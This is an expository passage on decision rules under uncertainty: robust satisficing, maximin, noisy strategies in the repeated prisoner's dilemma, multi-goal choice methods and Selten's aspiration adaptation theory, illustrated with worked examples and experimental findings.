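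Sniedovich concludes that the method does not deal with severe uncertainty at all, because if the estimate is good enough for the neighbourhood around it to matter most, the uncertainty isn't severe. This is right about the theory's larger claims, but the method is still useful when errors are moderate. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies the method with an older measure called the radius of stability. A controller's gain margin is a similar kind of measure, and it is useful because engineers' models are usually not far wrong.

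### Choosing the requirement and the set of probabilities

An agent using robust satisficing will choose A if it sets its requirement below 7.33 and B if it sets it above. This dependence on the requirement matters less when circumstances determine it, as they do for a hungry animal or a firm with a debt to repay. The college student has no such fixed requirement. They could compare how much error each option tolerates at several requirements, but would still have to decide how much performance to give up for a given gain in robustness.

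Maximin over a set of distributions has a similar problem. In the farmer's case, the choice depends only on the highest probability of a dry summer in the set, not on the best guess of 30%. The farmer plants potatoes if that highest probability is below 40%, maize between 40% and 50%, barley between 50% and 67%, and sorghum above that. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that the rule gives extreme distributions too much influence and neglects how acts perform under moderate ones.

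The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* argues that the rule does not even make an agent cautious. In its main example, an agent must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 (average: win $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 (average: win $5) | Win $10 |

Suppose the agent has no probabilities for the boxes but trusts the odds inside them. The lowest average payoff across the boxes is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the agent chooses A and almost certainly loses $1,000. The rule protects it against getting the worse box but not against the risk from the known odds inside a box. The post calls this division of uncertainty into two kinds arbitrary.

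The example treats dollars as utilities. An agent whose utilities reflected a strong dislike of losing $1,000 would choose drawer B under either rule. The post concludes that caution belongs in the utilities, where expected-utility maximisation already allows for it. This accounts for the dislike of losses, but it doesn't help the farmer who has already included that dislike and still can't settle on a probability.

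The post also gives the example of a tennis match that is already over. An agent that doesn't know who won might allow both 0% and 100% as the probability that a given player won. It would refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. Defenders of the rule could answer that this set of probabilities is unreasonably wide, but they would need a way to decide which sets are reasonable. The post accepts that the rule may be a useful heuristic for people, because they tend to be overconfident.

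### Robust satisficing in long-term policy

Governments face decisions whose effects will last for centuries, and nobody can give reliable probabilities for those effects. Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a guide to such decisions. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. Analysts simulate many possible futures, see how each policy performs in them, and look for policies that do reasonably well in most.

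In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 plausible combinations of values for the uncertain quantities and judged the policies by their regret. They then calculated how likely certain conditions would have to be for each policy to be the best. The combination was preferable if it was at least moderately likely both that climate change would do great damage and that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Policymakers can use a result like this without agreeing on exact probabilities.

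One difficulty is that counting futures may reintroduce probabilities. A policy that is acceptable in 1,400 of 1,611 futures looks more robust than one acceptable in 1,200, but only if all futures count equally. If the analysts had included more futures with severe climate damage, the ranking might have changed. An early paper on robustness in planning acknowledged that its measure was equivalent to giving all possibilities the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad take this concern seriously but suggest it may have an answer.

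Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust policy should only have to be good enough, when an agent could instead choose the policy that is best in the largest number of futures. Their answer draws on voting theory, with each future treated as a voter. Suppose the tax is best in four of ten futures, the subsidy in three and the combination in three. The tax wins if each voter supports only its favourite. But if the tax does badly in the other six futures and the combination is acceptable in all ten, the combination wins under approval voting, in which voters may support every option they find acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad think the advantages claimed for approval voting may help to justify robust satisficing, though the result still depends on what counts as acceptable.

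The method may be valuable partly because it improves the options before anyone chooses between them. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how analysts planning flood defences could use a first round of simulations to think of new wall designs and then test those too. This benefit does not depend on accepting any particular decision rule.

It is very hard to test whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term results, because the method is only a few decades old and the policies in question will take far longer to play out. Its supporters can point to failures of traditional methods under deep uncertainty, but Mogensen and Thorstad reply that these failures do not favour robust satisficing over other alternatives. They conclude that its appeal as a rule for long-term policy decisions must rest mainly on intuitions about what is reasonable.

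## Simple strategies in games with noise

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. Players also react to each other's choices, unlike the weather, which does not react to a farmer's choice of crop. One mistake can therefore set off a long chain of reactions. A player can also gain from following a simple rule, or even from being careless, because of how this affects the other players.

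### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting yields 2 more if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. Two players who maximise their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

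Repeating the game doesn't lead to cooperation if both players know when it will end. Suppose there are ten rounds. In the tenth, cooperation can't be rewarded later, so both players defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens before it, cooperating in the ninth brings no reward either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both defect from the start.

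This argument requires each player to expect the other to follow it. Suppose instead that the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the other player is likely to use tit-for-tat would therefore cooperate until the last round.

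Players cannot use backward induction if they don't know which round is the last. Axelrod (2000) gives this as the reason even egoists can develop cooperation. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round. If the chance of another round is w, the expected loss is 3w, so defecting has no expected net gain when w is at least two thirds.

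Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments between computer programs that played this game, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Tit-for-tat won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

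### Recovering from a mistake

The programs in these tournaments always carried out the moves they chose. Now suppose players occasionally make the wrong move. The table shows what happens after the first player defects by mistake, when both players use the same strategy. D/C means that the first player defects and the second cooperates. The last row gives each player's long-run average payoff if 1% of moves are mistakes.

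| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | D/C | D/C | D/C | D/C |
| 2 | C/D | C/D, or C/C if forgiven | D/D | C/D |
| 3 | D/C | D/C, or C/C if forgiven | C/C | C/C |
| 4 | C/D | C/D, or C/C if forgiven | C/C | C/C |
| Average payoff | 2.25 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.98 |

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 until the next mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, they return to mutual cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both defect until the next mistake. Both mistakes are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. All four outcomes are then equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the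 same as if both players tossed a coin for every move. Rarer mistakes delay this result but don't change it, because the players also take longer to return to cooperation.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and forgives each defection with probability 1/3. A mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before someone forgives. At these payoffs, a player who forgives more than a third of defections can be exploited. If the player forgives with probability q, an opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2, then loses 3 with probability 1 − q. The opponent has no net gain on average if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.

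Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes how Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested in 1991 whether such generosity could evolve. They simulated a population with 100 randomly chosen strategies that differed in how readily they forgave, and gave the more successful strategies more offspring. Constant defection took over. But when tit-for-tat made up even 1% of the initial population, it survived until the defectors had nobody left to exploit, and then spread. After about 300 generations, generous tit-for-tat had replaced tit-for-tat. A generous player cannot start this process, because it averages 0.67 against a constant defector, who gets 2.33.

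With win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Pavlov's second advantage is that it exploits unconditional cooperators, as Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*. A Pavlov player who defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates will keep defecting and earning 5. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread through a Pavlov population and make it vulnerable to defectors.

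Pavlov players do badly against constant defectors, though. They cooperate in every other round and average 0.5, while the defector averages 3. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, also show that a Pavlov population can resist every other strategy only if

T + w × 1 < 3 + w × 3,

where T is the payoff for defecting alone. With T = 5, this would require w to be greater than 1, which is impossible. With T = 4.5, it holds when w is above 0.75.

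In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake cooperates while the opponent retaliates once, and does not retaliate in turn. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared contrition with the other two remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrition was even better at restoring cooperation when they had.

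Contrition works only if both players know who made the mistake. If one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, each thinks their own retaliation is justified, and they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. Pavlov players recover from both misperceptions and wrong moves. The best remedy therefore depends on whether noise affects what players observe or how they carry out their moves, a difference that also mattered for controllers.

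### Tournaments with noise

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% of moves reversed, tit-for-tat lost its lead. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat cooperated in 70% of its moves and the winning program in 61%. Otto Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but has ways of escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks whether the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time, and if so starts to defect. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair to the original entrants, because nobody had told them to prepare for noise.

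Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies and analysed 1,150 tournaments, each with randomly chosen entrants and up to 10% of moves reversed. The best strategy, DBS, came first in at least half of its noisy tournaments. DBS is a complex program that builds a model of the opponent's strategy, tries to distinguish mistakes from real changes in behaviour, and searches ahead for the moves that earn most against that model. The second- and third-best strategies were a 16-state machine and a neural network that researchers had trained in games with noise.

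Plain tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all finished outside the top 15. Spiteful tit-for-tat came eighth, and Omega tit-for-tat, which adds a way to break cycles of retaliation, came 11th. Two of the top five programs had access to the match length and always defected in the last two rounds, which is a limited form of backward induction.

These results favour an optimiser that allows for noise over the famous simple rules, but the trained strategies had an advantage because their designers had trained them against many of the strategies they later met. Knight and colleagues found that some untrained programs also do well in a large, mixed field. They entered the original programs in a tournament with 272 strategies, and the best ranked 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5% noise. Mechanisms that had been of little use in Axelrod's friendly tournament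 helped here.

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a strategy should be generous when there is noise. The winners of noisy tournaments tended to cooperate about half the time after an opponent defected on them. Among all entrants, however, those that did so more often tended to rank lower, with a correlation of 0.34 between cooperating after such a defection and a worse rank. The right amount of generosity depends on the opponents, and generous strategies do worse when many of them are exploiters. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, similarly found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs.

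Some deterministic rules both recover from errors and protect against exploitation. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search through rules that depend on the last three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals". *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes these as combining a partner's cooperation with a rival's ability to defend itself. One of them is simple enough to state in plain language, although finding it took a massive computation.

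### When a noisy learner earns more

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) show in *Evolution of noisy learning in games* that noise in an agent's own processing can be an advantage when other agents react to it. In the earlier examples, such noise was only a handicap, and a procedure could at best limit the damage.

In their model, two players face the same game again and again. At each step, one of them gets a chance to change its action. This player compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other action would have earned against the opponent's current action, and switches with probability

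1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))).

The parameter β is the player's payoff sensitivity. With β = 0, the player picks either action with equal probability. With β = 2, it switches 88% of the time when switching would raise its payoff by 1, and 12% of the time when switching would lower its payoff by 1. With a very large β, it almost always picks the better action. The model includes no penalty for thinking, so nothing is deducted from a player's payoff for being more sensitive.

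This formula gives the average payoffs below for two games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For the formula, these payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The noisy learner has β = 2 and the sensitive one β = 5. The second game is Couto and colleagues' example of a snowdrift game, with β = 2 for the noisy learner and β = 16 for the sensitive one. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1.

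| Game | Both noisy | Noisy, against sensitive | Sensitive, against noisy | Both sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.67 | 0.97 | 1.98 | 1.21 |
| Snowdrift game | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a sensitive learner defects more often than a noisy one and earns more against either kind of opponent. But two sensitive learners do worse than two noisy ones, so the choice of sensitivity is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Couto and colleagues also let sensitivity evolve by giving learners with higher payoffs more offspring. In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity kept increasing and the population's average payoff fell. The exceptions were games in which a player gains very little by defecting against a cooperator.

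The University of Amsterdam explains the study using a shared office kitchen, which resembles a snowdrift game. Everyone wants the kitchen clean but would prefer someone else to clean it. Each player therefore does best by cooperating if the other defects and defecting if the other cooperates. Suppose the noisy player is cleaning while the sensitive one does nothing. Stopping would lower the noisy player's payoff by only 0.1, so it stops in 45% of its chances to switch. Neither player is then cleaning, and the sensitive player, which would gain 0.1 by starting, does so in 83% of its chances. The noisy player now gets 1.5 and is less likely to switch back by mistake, because that would lower its payoff by 0.5.

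The noisy learner earns 17% more than its sensitive opponent, but only about 1% more than it would if it were also sensitive. When sensitivity evolved in this game, it rose from zero and settled at 5.58, where neither noisier nor more precise learners could spread.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other hunter cooperates, but defecting by hunting hares is safer. In Couto and colleagues' example, sensitivity rose to about 3 and then the population split. One group evolved toward choosing almost at random and the other toward always choosing the best response. Two sensitive players mostly hunt hares. If one player is noisy, it sometimes hunts the stag by accident and the sensitive player joins in, so both gain. The split occurred only in games where defecting was safer. When cooperating was safer, sensitivity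 kept rising and both players benefited.

Noisy learning also evolved in some three-player games and, in at least some games, under each of four other learning rules. The results do depend on opponents adjusting to the noisy player's behaviour, and on comparing that player with precise but short-sighted learners, who consider the immediate payoff of a switch and ignore how the opponent will react. Noise is a crude substitute for anticipating that reaction and committing to a strategy that exploits it. In the snowdrift example, a player who foresaw the sensitive opponent's reaction could defect all the time. The opponent would then cooperate 83% of the time, and the defector would average 1.25, compared with the noisy learner's 0.74.

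### Satisficing and limited foresight in a single game

A simple rule can also work as a commitment when the players meet only once. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2024), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 10 from mutual cooperation and 11 from defecting against a cooperator. If both players are satisficers with an aspiration level of 10, they treat 10 and 11 as equally good, so neither has a reason to defect against a cooperator. A player who started to care about the extra point would not gain by it, because the opponent would respond to the change.

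This requires the players to detect and respond to each other's standards, perhaps through long experience with people of different kinds. If they rarely can, satisficing brings no strategic benefit, and only the ordinary equilibria remain, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An agent that secretly abandoned its aspiration level would get 11.

Backward induction can also fail in a single game that has several steps. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes. In one version the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at each step, so it is worth 16 by the sixth turn. The backward induction solution is still for the first player to take the larger share immediately, but people rarely do so.

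Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, simulated a population of players who reason a limited number of steps ahead and can err at each step. The strategy of taking at once died out. The most successful players reasoned only one or two steps ahead and erred toward expecting the game to last longer. As in Couto and colleagues' model, thinking does not reduce a player's payoff, but each further step of reasoning magnifies the errors of earlier steps. With an error rate of 0.19, fitted to one experiment, one-step reasoning took over under strong selection. With a rate of 0.06, fitted to another, two-step reasoning was the most common. Because the error rates were fitted to human choices, the model's resemblance to human behaviour is only weak evidence that people's biases evolved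 in this way.

### Opponents who exploit a fixed rule

If a player always follows the same rule, opponents can learn it. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. According to Discover, someone entered it in the second, where it finished 24th because other programs defected every other round. A program that does this never triggers retaliation and averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points a round, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. Against generous tit-for-tat, defecting every other round earns only 3, no more than steady cooperation, because the defector cannot know which defections will go unpunished.

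A fixed rule can also exploit a player who optimises. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses rules that force a gap between the user's payoff and the opponent's. Under one such rule, the user cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round: 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns the opponent 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. But two extortioners who play each other end up defecting permanently. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortioners do poorly in tournaments because they try to exploit everyone, including strong opponents with whom they would score higher by cooperating.

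Boerlijst and colleagues describe rules against which an opponent gains nothing by optimising. If a player cooperates with probabilities of 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the same four outcomes, every opponent gets an average payoff of exactly 2, whether that opponent always cooperates, always defects or uses the most sophisticated program available.

The danger of being predictable is greatest in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty has these chances of scoring:

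| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick right | 90% | 70% |

A simple rule is to treat the keeper's two choices as equally likely and pick the side with the higher average scoring rate, which is the right (80%, against 70% for the left). The rule does well against a keeper who dives at random, but a keeper who has studied the player will dive right every time and reduce the scoring rate to 70%.

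Equilibrium play protects against this. If the player kicks left one time in three, at random, the chance of scoring is 76.7% whichever way the keeper dives, even if the keeper knows the probabilities. This is the maximin rule applied to random choices, and it has the usual drawback. If a keeper always dived left, the equilibrium player would still score only 76.7% of the time, while a player who noticed and kicked right would score 90%.

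The guarantee also depends on knowing the payoffs. If the true chance of scoring on the right against a keeper who dives right is 60% instead of 70%, the same mixture guarantees only 70%. The best mixture would then guarantee 72.9%, and always kicking right would guarantee 60%.

Halpern and colleagues prove that satisficing gives no strategic advantage in zero-sum games. If a commitment to treat different outcomes as equally good helped one player, it would hurt the other, who would do better to ignore it. In equilibrium, both players therefore get what they could have guaranteed themselves anyway.

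Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium play may guarantee very little. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at most 1 per round, by always defecting. If the game has no known end and the players care enough about later rounds, almost any possible pair of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1 can occur in some equilibrium. Telling players to choose an equilibrium strategy then gives them little guidance, and insisting on the guarantee would mean giving up the 3 per round that cooperation can bring.

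## Resolving conflicts between goals

Each player in these games had a single payoff to raise. Most agents have several goals, such as a high salary and a short commute, and often can't do better on one without doing worse on another. They can combine the goals into one score and maximise it, or follow a procedure that never puts the goals on a common scale.

### Weighted sums

The standard method is a weighted sum. The agent scores each option on every goal, multiplies each score by a weight for the goal's importance, and picks the option with the highest total:

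w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The weights set exchange rates between goals. If each $1,000 of annual salary has a weight of 1 and each hour of daily commuting has a weight of −8, the agent would give up to $8,000 a year to save an hour a day. Weights also depend on the units, so an agent that starts recording its commute in minutes must divide the commuting weight by 60. Simon doubted that people generally have such weights. His example was someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and the pleasantness of the work, which have no common denominator.

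An agent that adds up weighted scores cannot select some options, whatever weights it uses. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. With weights of w and 1 − w, their totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced option. An agent that instead requires a score of at least 3 on both goals would select it.

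Some other ways of combining scores avoid this limit of simple sums. If the agent adds the square roots of the scores, so that each further point on a goal counts for less, the totals are 3.16, 3.16 and 4, and the balanced option wins. But the balanced option is a poor choice if the agent can divide its time equally between the other two, because that yields (5, 5).

### Strict priority

An agent that uses lexicographic choice compares options on its most important goal and looks at the next goal only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The agent needs to rank its goals but not weight them. Take-the-best treats cues in the same way.

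The drawback is that the smallest advantage on the first goal outweighs any advantage on the others. If pay comes first, a job paying $50,001 beats one paying $50,000 with half the commute. If the agent measures its first goal finely, exact ties almost never occur, so the other goals almost never count. When two options are nearly equal on the first goal, noise in measuring it determines which one the agent chooses.

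Treating small differences as ties is a natural remedy, but it can produce cycles. Suppose someone ignores salary differences under $2,000 and compares holidays instead.

| Job | Salary | Weeks of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 4 |
| B | $48,500 | 5 |
| C | $47,000 | 6 |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the salaries count as equal and the preferred job has longer holidays. But A pays $3,000 more than C, so they prefer A to C. Fixed salary bands would prevent the cycle, since each job belongs to one band whatever it is compared with. However, two jobs whose salaries are a dollar above and a dollar below the edge of a band would then count as different.

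### Elimination by aspects

In *Elimination by aspects*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1972) proposed that people choose by eliminating options in stages. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a price below some limit. At each stage, the person picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. They stop when one option remains.

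In *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, Kohli and Jedidi (2015) illustrate the process with an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A shopper can buy either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony or a recording of a Debussy suite. Suppose "Beethoven" has a weight of 11, "Debussy" has a weight of 9, and the differences between the two Beethoven recordings hardly matter. The shopper then buys the Debussy 45% of the time and each Beethoven recording 27.5% of the time. If the shop stocked only one of the Beethoven recordings, the Debussy would still sell 45% of the time. If the shopper instead chose each recording with a probability proportional to its weight, adding the second Beethoven recording would reduce the Debussy's share to 9/31, or 29%, even though the shopper's interest in Debussy hadn't changed.

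This behaviour is reasonable, but it violates some common standards of consistency. The shopper buys a Beethoven recording more often than the Debussy when it is the only Beethoven in the shop, but less often when there is a second one. Another standard is strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they should choose X over Z at least as often as they choose X over Y and at least as often as they choose Y over Z. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that this is logically equivalent to a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose one copy of a Beethoven recording comes with a free poster. The shopper always prefers it to the same recording without a poster, and prefers the plain recording to the Debussy 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity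 then requires them to choose the copy with the poster over the Debussy every time, but a poster should hardly settle the choice between two composers. Elimination by aspects predicts that they will choose it close to 55% of the time.

Kohli and Jedidi also prove that elimination by aspects is equivalent to strict priority with a noisy order of goals. On each occasion, every aspect gets a value made up of a fixed part and a random error. The shopper ranks the aspects by these values and then chooses lexicographically. This agrees with Tversky's view that the order is fixed at any moment but changes with the person's state of mind.

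The result can depend on how someone else arranges the comparisons, and *Agendas and Consumer Choice* analyses this possibility for several choice rules. Suppose the shopper compares the Debussy with one Beethoven recording and then the winner with the other, picking an aspect afresh each time. The Debussy must win both comparisons, so its chance of being chosen falls to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If the shopper chooses between the two Beethoven recordings first, the chance remains 45%. The order of comparisons makes no difference if the shopper keeps the same priorities throughout the visit.

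### A minimum level for every goal

Simon proposed that a person with several goals set an aspiration level for each and accept an option that reaches all of those levels. He applied the same rule to groups whose members want different things, where each member's payoff must be acceptable to that member, and to acts with uncertain results, where every possible outcome must be good enough.

As in Simon's chess example, checking requirements is usually much easier than finding the best option. He also used the example of planning a mobilisation with limited labour and steel. To get the largest possible output, a planner must compare all the plans that stay within those limits. If only a certain output is needed, the planner can treat it as one more requirement and stop at the first plan that meets them all.

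If several options pass, the agent takes the first one it finds. If none pass, it can lower its levels or look for more options, and Simon expected more persistent agents to rely more on looking. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to accept the options as given and tried to invent safer ones.

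The number of acceptable options can fall abruptly as aspiration levels rise. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, asked people to divide money between a bond and a risky asset. The split affected their chance of winning €14 instead of €4. Some participants had to set one aspiration level for a good market and another for a bad one. In a version with 2 units of money and a bond return of 0.4, investing i in the risky asset gives a chance of (2 − i)(0.4 + i) in a good market, capped at 1, and (2 − i) × 0.4 in a bad one.

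| Required chance, good market | Required chance, bad market | Investments that meet both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| 100% | 74% | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| 100% | 75% | none |

Richard Cyert and James March described how companies deal with such conflicts in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). A company has goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and different departments care about different ones. Managers set an acceptable level for each goal and attend to the goals one at a time, usually when a problem arises with one of them. They might smooth production first and satisfy customers later, without deciding how much of one goal they would give up for the other.

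This spares the company an argument about how to weight its goals, but it can be wasteful. A manager who cuts stocks to save money and then rebuilds them when customers complain of shortages pays for both changes. Cyert and March thought companies tolerate such inconsistencies because they usually have some slack, meaning more resources than they need. A company without slack has more reason to work out the trade-off.

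### Aspiration adaptation theory

The economist Reinhard Selten combined these ideas into an exact procedure, which he and Heinz Sauermann first published in German in 1962. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) argues that people cannot follow Bayesian decision theory because checking a body of judgements for consistency is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty is real for probabilities of many logically connected statements, but the argument is too pessimistic about simple rankings, since an agent can quickly search even a long list of preferences for cycles.

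The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent chooses several goal variables, such as profit and market share, without assuming any exchange rate between them.
2. It divides each variable into steps. The combinations of steps form a grid, and the agent's aspiration level is one point on the grid.
3. It ranks the goals by urgency, which determines which one it tries to raise first. The ranking may differ from one point on the grid to another.
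4. If the current point is feasible, the agent tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is impossible, it tries the next most urgent.
5. If the current point is not feasible, the agent lowers one particular goal, the retreat variable, step by step until the point becomes feasible. It then tries to raise goals again.
6. When the point is feasible and the agent cannot raise any goal, it stops and carries out the plan that achieves this point. In the next period, it starts from there.

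The agent doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but can find out for any point it considers. For example, a chief executive might ask the departments whether they could achieve a certain profit and a certain market share at the same time.

Suppose that profit and market share can total at most 7 steps, that profit is more urgent and that market share is the retreat variable. A company starting at (3, 3) raises profit and reaches (4, 3). Neither (5, 3) nor (4, 4) is feasible, so it stops. A competitor then appears and the limit falls to 5. The company lowers market share to 2, finds that (4, 2) still exceeds the limit, and settles at (4, 1). It does not consider whether (3, 2) would have been better, because that would require comparing a step of profit with a step of market share.

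If the competitor then leaves and the limit returns to 7, the company rises to (5, 1) and then (6, 1), because profit is still more urgent, instead of going back to (4, 3). A temporary problem has permanently changed the balance between its goals. The company can avoid this by making market share the more urgent goal whenever it is below 3. It would then rise from (4, 1) to (4, 2) and (4, 3).

*Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) treats uncertainty as another source of goals. An agent can use goal variables related to risk instead of calculating with probabilities. For example, a bank can set a goal for the highest loan default rate it could survive. As with robust satisficing, the bank needs no probabilities for different default rates, but it has to decide which rates are worth preparing for.

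### The monopoly experiment

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, tested the procedure on 63 people who each ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants knew which variables influenced which and where there were delays, but not how large any effect was. Their pay depended on total profit. In each period they could choose goal variables, such as profit, product quality or brand awareness, and set a level for each. The computer then reported whether the levels were feasible and whether any could be higher.

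Selten's lecture also reports that the final set of goals for a period contained more than one variable in 92% of cases. Participants mostly adjusted their levels as the theory predicts, raising exactly one when they could, lowering exactly one when they had to, and otherwise moving on to the next period.

To do well, a participant had to watch current profit, investment in quality and spending on the brand. Neglecting quality raises profit immediately but loses customers later. Participants whose goals covered all three areas more often tended to earn more. The most successful had goals for all three in every period and earned over 94% of the profit that exact optimisation with full knowledge of the market would have achieved.

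People who stuck to the same goals also tended to earn higher profits. This does not show that persistence itself helps, because people who understood the market may have chosen good goals early and had no reason to change them. Someone who persisted with profit as their only goal would presumably have done badly.

In an earlier report, *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008), many participants reached a point where their aspiration levels hardly changed, and these participants tended to earn more. But some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable one. They had reason to, because the procedure stops wherever no single step upward is possible, without testing whether lowering one goal would allow a large gain in another.

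A second experiment provides better evidence that setting goals affects decisions, because it included a comparison group. Participants ran a financial institution and knew that a severe crisis was very likely at some point, but not how many borrowers would default in it. One group set goals, such as the default rate the institution could survive, while the other directly chose its investments and borrowing. As quiet periods passed, the group that chose directly took more and more risk, while risk-taking in the group that set goals stayed more level. Selten's explanation is that people learn nothing about crises from quiet periods, and that having to set a goal for surviving a crisis makes them notice this.

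In both experiments, the computer correctly told participants what was feasible, which gave the procedure a large advantage. Real departments may be mistaken about what is feasible, or may have reasons to call an ambitious target impossible.

### Predicting how people search and negotiate

Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (2009), looked for signs of the theory in programs that students had written. In one task, a program had to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each shop visited cost 15. The best rule is to buy at the first price below 789, however many shops the program has visited. At 789, visiting another shop would lower the price paid by 15 on average, which equals the cost of the visit.

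None of the 41 programs followed the optimal rule. Judges found that about 73% of them bought a television immediately if its price was below some threshold, but after a certain number of shops bought the cheapest one seen so far. Rosenfeld and Kraus count this as a retreat from an aspiration. On average, the programs paid about 5% more than the optimum.

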